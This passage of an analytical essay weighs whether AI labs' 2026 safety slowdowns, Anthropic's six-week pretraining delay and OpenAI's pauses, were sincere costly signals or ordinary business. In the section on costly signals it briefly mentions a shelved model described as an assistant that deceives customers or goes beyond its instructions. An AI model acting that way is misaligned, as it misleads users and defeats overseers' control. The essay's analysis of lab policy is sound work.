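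The AI Futures Project estimates, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research and development continues in the meantime. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose the new model would have made Anthropic's research 6% faster from the day it was ready. By getting it six weeks late, the company would lose 6% of six weeks' progress, or about two and a half days.

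Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay. His group also wants a far longer slowdown, so it has no reason to be generous to Anthropic. More importantly, the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, whereas Anthropic wanted the time to prepare for them. If better security stops a thief from copying the AI model, the six weeks will have reduced the risk even if they did not delay the model.

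Moving staff may matter more than the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). By comparison, Olson counted only about 373 safety staff at four leading labs in March, though that count may not have included security engineers.

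Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise while AI took over AI research would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the same AI Futures Project forecasting model as Lifland, so its result isn't independent confirmation. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

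Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60-day wait he proposes as a legal minimum would gain about four months by Gould and Bostock's calculation. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

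A delay of a few days can still be worth a lot if the risk is as high as people at the labs say. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% and a year's delay would remove a tenth of it. A delay of two and a half days would then lower the chance by about 68 in a million, which is worth roughly $230 billion to the US population at Jones's valuation. The same reduction is worth about $70 million to the owners of a $1 trillion company.

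On those assumptions, society gains far more from the delay than it loses, while Anthropic's shareholders probably lose more than they gain, so the company did more than their financial interest required. But the next few days of delay would be worth about as much to society as the first few. Anthropic could justify stopping at six weeks only by showing that the losses from waiting rise steeply after that. In Gan's most dangerous case, the common rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% adds 51 months.

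### Which steps came before trouble

All of OpenAI's steps followed an incident or a bad test result. A responsible company should react this way, but a company that cared nothing about catastrophe would do much the same, because another security breach or failed test could bring lawsuits and lost customers. Acting before anything goes wrong is therefore better evidence that a company believes the risk is high.

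Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model could do, before a general release could cause harm. When it refused the Pentagon's terms, it was resisting government pressure to loosen its restrictions. Resisting such pressure is better evidence of commitment than giving in to a regulator who wants more caution.

Anthropic's training delay is the clearest case of a company acting before an incident, if Amodei's account is right. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company had no credible concern that one had occurred. This doesn't rule out other kinds of pressure. Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many of the labs' employees feared their most powerful models were unsafe to release. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions were building in Washington as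 the balance of power there was about to shift.

The announcement also came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in an offering that raised $81 billion. The company could have waited until it had the money. But newly public companies usually want to avoid disappointing shareholders, so incentive timing would also predict that Anthropic would avoid a costly delay so soon after the offering.

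Anthropic's statements changed during the year. In June it published a report calling on leading labs to slow down or temporarily pause, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in prevention was no longer enough and that labs had to slow the improvement of their models. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. New evidence may have changed his mind, but Anthropic didn't announce its own delay until eleven weeks after the essay.

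### What competitors did

Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay the day it appeared. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips most labs use, had already argued against a slowdown. Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). No joint pause followed. OpenAI paused by itself from 20 September until 1 October, and Anthropic's delay began only in November.

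Google, meanwhile, released four models in seven weeks. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked the newest of them third in mid-November, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore still in the top two after its two pauses, which makes it harder to argue that a lab can't stop for a few weeks without falling behind. The effect of Anthropic's delay on its position won't be clear until its next model is ready. A day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's recent leap to AI improving itself, so Anthropic was slowing down just as a strong competitor accelerated.

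The labs did copy each other in sharing information. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

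Labs rarely release such data, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sustain a slowdown more easily when they can see each other's progress. The exchange also gives some support to Amodei's "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices, although here OpenAI went first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence, and that even its best safety practices are inadequate.

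### Costly signals or good management

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't clearly a costly signal. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might also have waited for a better version. Monitoring also serves OpenAI's commercial interests, because it protects the company from another embarrassing and expensive breach.

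The pauses may also have cost less than they appear to. By 11 September, demand for the newly launched GPT-6 Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. During such a shortage, a company that pauses training can use the freed chips to serve customers, and the revenue might offset part of the pause's cost. It is not known whether OpenAI did this.

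A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised a similar doubt about Anthropic, suggesting that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that Amodei had committed himself so publicly that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. This is a fair point, and the six METR staff with access to Anthropic's internal systems make deception riskier still. But the METR staff would find it hard to establish when the run would have started without safety concerns.

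Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. The rise could have had other causes, and Amodei couldn't have counted on it. But if investors come to reward such delays, insincere companies will also have a reason to announce them.

Anthropic's costly steps also have to be weighed against its efforts to speed up. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and an in-house team to design chips. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions that predated his call for a slowdown. That reasonably defends their timing, but Anthropic will still have the computing power when the delay ends and could use it to make up the lost weeks.

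Several of these steps were probably both sincere and good business. The Pentagon refusal and the training delay are the hardest to explain as business alone. Although the refusal concerned different dangers and the delay is small compared with the risk Amodei describes, both suggest that the company cares.

Eight steps at two companies within ten months are too few to show how labs generally behave. Companies also publicize the sacrifices that make them look good, while a lab that quietly postpones a model for safety may never appear in a table like the one above. The same months brought security incidents, an election and Anthropic's share sale, so nobody can isolate the effect of the leaders' beliefs. Anthropic's January decision on whether to extend its delay will be more informative if its security is still not good enough and a competitor has moved ahead, because it would then lose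 much more by extending the delay than it did by starting it.
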